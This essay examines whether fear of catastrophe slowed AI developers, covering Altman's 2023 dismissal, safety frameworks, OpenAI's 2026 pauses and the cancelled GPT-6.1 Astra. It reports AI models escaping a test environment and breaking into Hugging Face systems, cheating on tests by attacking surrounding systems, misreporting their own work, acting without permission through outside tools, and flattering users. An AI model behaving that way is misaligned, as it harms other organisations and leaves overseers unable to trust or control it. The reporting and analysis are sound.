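On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. A non-profit controlled the company, and its charter put humanity's interests ahead of investors'. Many people therefore assumed the directors had seen something dangerous and tried to stop it.

The evidence that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman out of fear is mixed. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran the company afterwards, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events for OpenAI and, according to the company's March 2024 summary, found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said in May 2024 that he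 had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes.

These accounts can all be true. Directors who think their company's product could cause a catastrophe have more reason than most to insist on a chief executive whose word they can trust. Fear could have made them less willing to tolerate behaviour that another board would have accepted, even if no particular model had alarmed them.

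Altman's dismissal from OpenAI lasted five days. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. If the directors had meant to slow OpenAI down, opposition from staff and investors stopped them.

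### Written promises

A safety framework is supposed to settle such disputes in advance by stating what a company will do if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI (2023) described plans for one the following month, ahead of Britain's AI Safety Summit, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024. Governments' interest in catastrophic risk therefore influenced at least the timing.

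For the first few years, these frameworks mainly affected how companies released models. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. It released the model anyway, with the stronger safeguards its framework required.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI later weakened their promises because of competition. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* that allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without similar protections. OpenAI promised to do so openly and to remain more careful than that competitor. In February 2026, *TIME* reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to stop training more capable models whenever it could not guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued that it would help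 nobody for Anthropic to stop while others continued.

OpenAI's framework kept a stricter rule for the most dangerous models. If a model reaches the level OpenAI calls *Critical*, the company must have sufficient safeguards during development, even if it never intends to release the model. An internal group of leaders recommends the safeguards. Top management can reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees management's decisions. Nobody knew how OpenAI would apply this rule until one of its models might have reached that level.

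### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

After its models escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused *reinforcement learning* on its latest models for two weeks. This stage of training rewards a model for completing tasks well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes these measures and adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

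On 7 August OpenAI had announced a problem with Astra, a model that played no part in the break-in. Early tests could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, so OpenAI stopped some work on it until the company could meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model's development because the model might be used to attack other computers.

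The slowdown clearly burdened OpenAI, which wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Anthropic was not bearing the same burden at the time. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that four days before OpenAI's statement, Anthropic had said its own safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary.

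The two-week pause could have happened without any fear of a larger catastrophe. Almost any company would interrupt its tests after its software had broken into another firm's computers, if only to avoid being sued. The restrictions on Astra are better evidence that fear slowed a company, because Astra had not attacked anyone. OpenAI restricted work on it because of what it might be able to do, under a framework the company first drafted in 2023, when warnings of catastrophe were front-page news. Fear in 2023 may therefore have helped to slow work on Astra three years later.

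OpenAI had other reasons for caution. Several senior people who worked on safety or ethics had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have followed without a pause. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) notes that Bernie Sanders was also threatening action in the Senate. But the public alarm that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic cannot have caused the slowdown, because he resigned three weeks after OpenAI's statement.

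The pauses were short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the large training run restarted on 28 August. It also confirms that Astra had reached the Critical level, meaning it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at first to a limited set of organisations.

OpenAI seems to have used the time to make its models safer. It built a test in which a model facing very difficult or impossible tasks could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, after an incident had shown it what to look for. Toner, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, called the slowdown a positive sign. She argued that pacing should mean giving a company enough time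 to meet reasonable safety standards, not imposing a fixed delay.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on companies to improve their models more slowly. He wrote that two developments had convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar group of AI agents could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He did not cite public opinion, although a chief executive who was responding to it would have little reason to admit this.

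| Step | What it involves | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators have continuing access, much like employees, to check safety practices and report incidents | Anthropic committed itself immediately and wants governments to require the same of others |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Competitors, and governments where the law stands in the way |
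| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones | Foreign governments, above all China's |

Only the commitment to embedded evaluators binds Anthropic, and it does not by itself slow the company down. Amodei describes the evaluators' job as verifying, reporting and assessing. He considers them essential to any later agreement because they could discover that the company was breaking a promise to slow down. But Anthropic had made no promise about how fast it would develop models. Amodei also wrote that pacing does not mean stopping training, and that progress "will still seem fast".

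### What the others endorsed

The heads of Anthropic's main competitors responded to the essay within nine hours, and Berkowitz (2026) quotes their replies in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Musk wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, was more guarded, writing that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that "the details need working through". None of these replies committed a company to a date, a limit or an inspection.

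Altman had already discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies at a recent staff meeting, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), so he was not simply following Amodei. The same article reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. That shortage may have made it easier than usual for OpenAI to support a slowdown.

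Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Waiting could be expensive, since a listing would have raised money and let staff and early investors sell their shares. But companies put off listings for many reasons, and OpenAI can still list later.

David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators, dared it and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". The challenge is partly fair, but a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down may still refuse to do so alone, for the reasons Kaplan gave.

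### What the companies had done by December

Anthropic's models kept improving. According to the company's announcement on 9 November, its new Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of a set of real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. Claude Opus 5.5, which was out by September, completed about 21%. Anthropic might have advanced even faster without the essay, but those results show no sign that it had slowed down.

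It is less clear how far Anthropic had got with embedding evaluators. In October METR, the evaluation group that Amodei had named as an example, published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report. METR thought the company was probably right that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had shown METR examples that it withheld from the public, and these examples made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker. Such public criticism does Anthropic some harm, but reviewing a report is a much smaller task than working inside the company, and the risk report predated the essay.

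In September OpenAI also promised to work with other companies on voluntary standards, with or without government support. On 28 September its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document why a major training run is safe before continuing it. In October the company still planned to publish concrete proposals on pacing "soon", according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. By 1 December Altman and Greg Brockman had proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate at each threshold, but Altman and Brockman had not yet specified the thresholds or how a company would pass them, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

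Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, do not seem to have announced any model delays since their leaders endorsed the essay. In November, Musk predicted that his next model, Grok 5, would overtake Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months, according to International Business Times. He may still think that Amodei is right, but he spoke as if he was competing to have the best model.

### The model OpenAI did not release

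The strongest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was also more deceptive, not always telling users the truth about what it had and had not done, and more likely to continue without permission, sometimes using outside tools or services when this might be unsafe.

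OpenAI gave up a finished flagship model, so the decision passes the test of cost. Whether it passes the test of cause depends on what would have happened in a calmer month. There are two main explanations:

- *Public fear*: three weeks after Coxon's resignation, with elections approaching, OpenAI could not afford to release a model that might cause another incident.
- *Internal test results*: researchers found specific faults that would have stopped the release anyway.

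OpenAI's other releases that month support the second explanation. It launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before it abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026). The public was just as frightened then, so fear alone did not stop the company from releasing models. The comparison is imperfect, because Sol is a cheaper line than Astra and OpenAI may have considered it less risky. The faults Jain described were also specific and measured against the previous model, which would be surprising in an excuse invented to calm the public.

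However, a company still has to choose how bad a test result must be to stop a release. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model even though some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users excessively. By September 2026 the company was stopping a model before release. It may have become stricter because of the break-in at Hugging Face, because agents can do more damage than a flattering chatbot, or because the public and politicians were watching. So OpenAI probably stopped this particular model because of the test results, but several kinds of fear may have led it to raise its standard.

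A commercial motive is also possible. Jain said the model was not reliable enough to release safely, but even customers who don't fear a catastrophe would not want an AI agent that works unsupervised to misreport what it has done.

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra instead in mid-November, so customers waited roughly two to six weeks longer than planned for a new flagship. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, says that the company's stricter requirements were slowing its releases. In December the security company Gray Swan reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had cheated in 0.8% of test runs, the lowest rate of any model it tested. Running GPT-6.1 Astra through the same tests would show how much the delay had reduced cheating.

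| Decision | Did it cost the company? | Did fear of catastrophe cause it? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Claude (2022) | Yes, the chance to launch first | Probably | No, it ended after ChatGPT |
| Companies' response to the pause letter (2023) | No, nobody paused | – | – |
| OpenAI's board dismisses Altman (2023) | Yes, nearly all the staff threatened to leave | Disputed | No, five days |
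| Written safety frameworks (from 2023) | Little before 2026 | Partly | Partly, after weakening |
| OpenAI's two-week training pause (2026) | Yes | Unclear, an accident could explain it | The pause ended but stricter controls remained |
| OpenAI restricts work on Astra (August 2026) | Yes | Probably, through the framework | Until release, with some limits on access afterwards |
| Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators (September 2026) | Little so far | Probably | Too early to tell |
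| Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorse pacing (September 2026) | No | Unclear | Too early to tell |
| OpenAI puts off its share listing (September 2026) | Possibly a great deal | Unclear | Too early to tell |
| OpenAI abandons GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Yes, a flagship model | Partly, through test results | The model stayed unreleased, but its successor came within weeks |

No decision clearly passes all three tests. The most expensive decisions were made in 2026, and none of them delayed a company's release of a more capable model by more than a few months.

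### How would anyone measure a slowdown?

Companies that agree to slow down need to agree on what they are slowing. Governments have often used the amount of computation that goes into training a model as their measure, because it is easy to count. California's SB 53, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published by Anthropic on 4 December 2026, Kaplan shows why computation is a poor measure of what models can do. He writes that most of the recent growth in capabilities has come from better algorithms rather than more computation. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were more capable than any earlier model. A limit at that level would therefore have missed many of the models it was meant to catch.

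A limit on computation would also become weaker every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient annually. At that rate, after two years a company could use the same amount of computation to train a model that would originally have needed 36 times as much. However, Kaplan considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so limiting it could slow the discovery of better algorithms.

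OpenAI has suggested a different measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text (lower is better). It has published how its models' perplexity has changed over time, and proposes using this alongside other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Such measures would help outsiders check whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down, but as of early December no company had announced a limit based on either proposal.

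### Competition and investors

Executives who fear AI still have reasons to keep developing it. *Pacing the Frontier* described competitive pressure that had already led Anthropic and OpenAI to weaken their safety frameworks.

Competition with China also limits what American companies could do together. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, Amodei says that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. He also hopes that slowing down could give safety researchers an extra year or two. But the best Chinese models with downloadable weights are only some months behind the best American ones. If the lead is that small, American companies could not slow down for that long under his rule unless China slowed down too or the United States increased its lead.

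Investors can punish a company for caution even if they agree about the danger. If OpenAI delays a model by three months and Anthropic does not, customers may switch, and the next investors will pay less for OpenAI's shares. Both companies expect to go public, after which their share prices would reflect such judgements every day. Freedman told Axios that the length and strength of the companies' efforts would depend on market pressures and on how hard it is to verify that a model is aligned.

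### Antitrust law

Companies could remove some of this pressure by slowing down together, but American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. An agreement to improve products more slowly could leave customers paying the same price for a worse model.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. To win, the subscribers would normally have to show an agreement, since rivals may lawfully reach the same conclusion separately. Musk, Altman and Hassabis looked united when they endorsed a competitor's essay within nine hours, but their replies contained no specific commitments.

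The companies' vague endorsements commit them to little and are hard to challenge in court. A binding limit on the rate of progress, which Amodei's second step calls for, would be much easier to challenge, and a safety motive might not protect it. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' society's ban on members bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected this defence.

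Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety with each other. Altman replied that safety work need not wait for one, which is true of anything a company does alone. No antitrust rule stopped OpenAI from abandoning GPT-6.1 Astra or Anthropic from inviting evaluators in. In November, most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

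Any waiver would also need support from an administration that doubts the danger. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI.

### Whose fear?

Executives' fear alone cannot explain the timing of the 2026 slowdowns. Altman called superintelligence a threat to humanity in 2015, and he and Amodei both spent years warning about AI while building it, so something else must have changed by August 2026. The companies cite the break-in at Hugging Face, models with new abilities and the faster pace of research. Executives who were already afraid may have been more willing to act on these developments.

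Employees had more direct influence. Researchers at OpenAI raised the concerns that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. By 2026 the risk of staff leaving was also a reason to be more careful, since both companies were competing for people who could easily find another job. But staff do not always want their employer to slow down. By threatening to leave in 2023, OpenAI's employees brought back the chief executive the board had dismissed.

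Public fear probably had more effect on what companies said than on which models they released. All four companies faced the same frightened public in September, but only OpenAI is known to have abandoned a model, and its test results gave it a reason to. Public alarm made new laws more likely. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms it had not chosen. That could explain why Musk, whose company announced no delay, quickly agreed with a rival.

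Internal records could show which fear mattered most. OpenAI must know when its researchers reported the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, whether its managers discussed the news coverage or the elections, and whether they would have accepted the same results in June. The subscribers sued to stop companies from slowing down, and if the case goes far enough for their lawyers to demand such documents, it may reveal why the companies slowed down.
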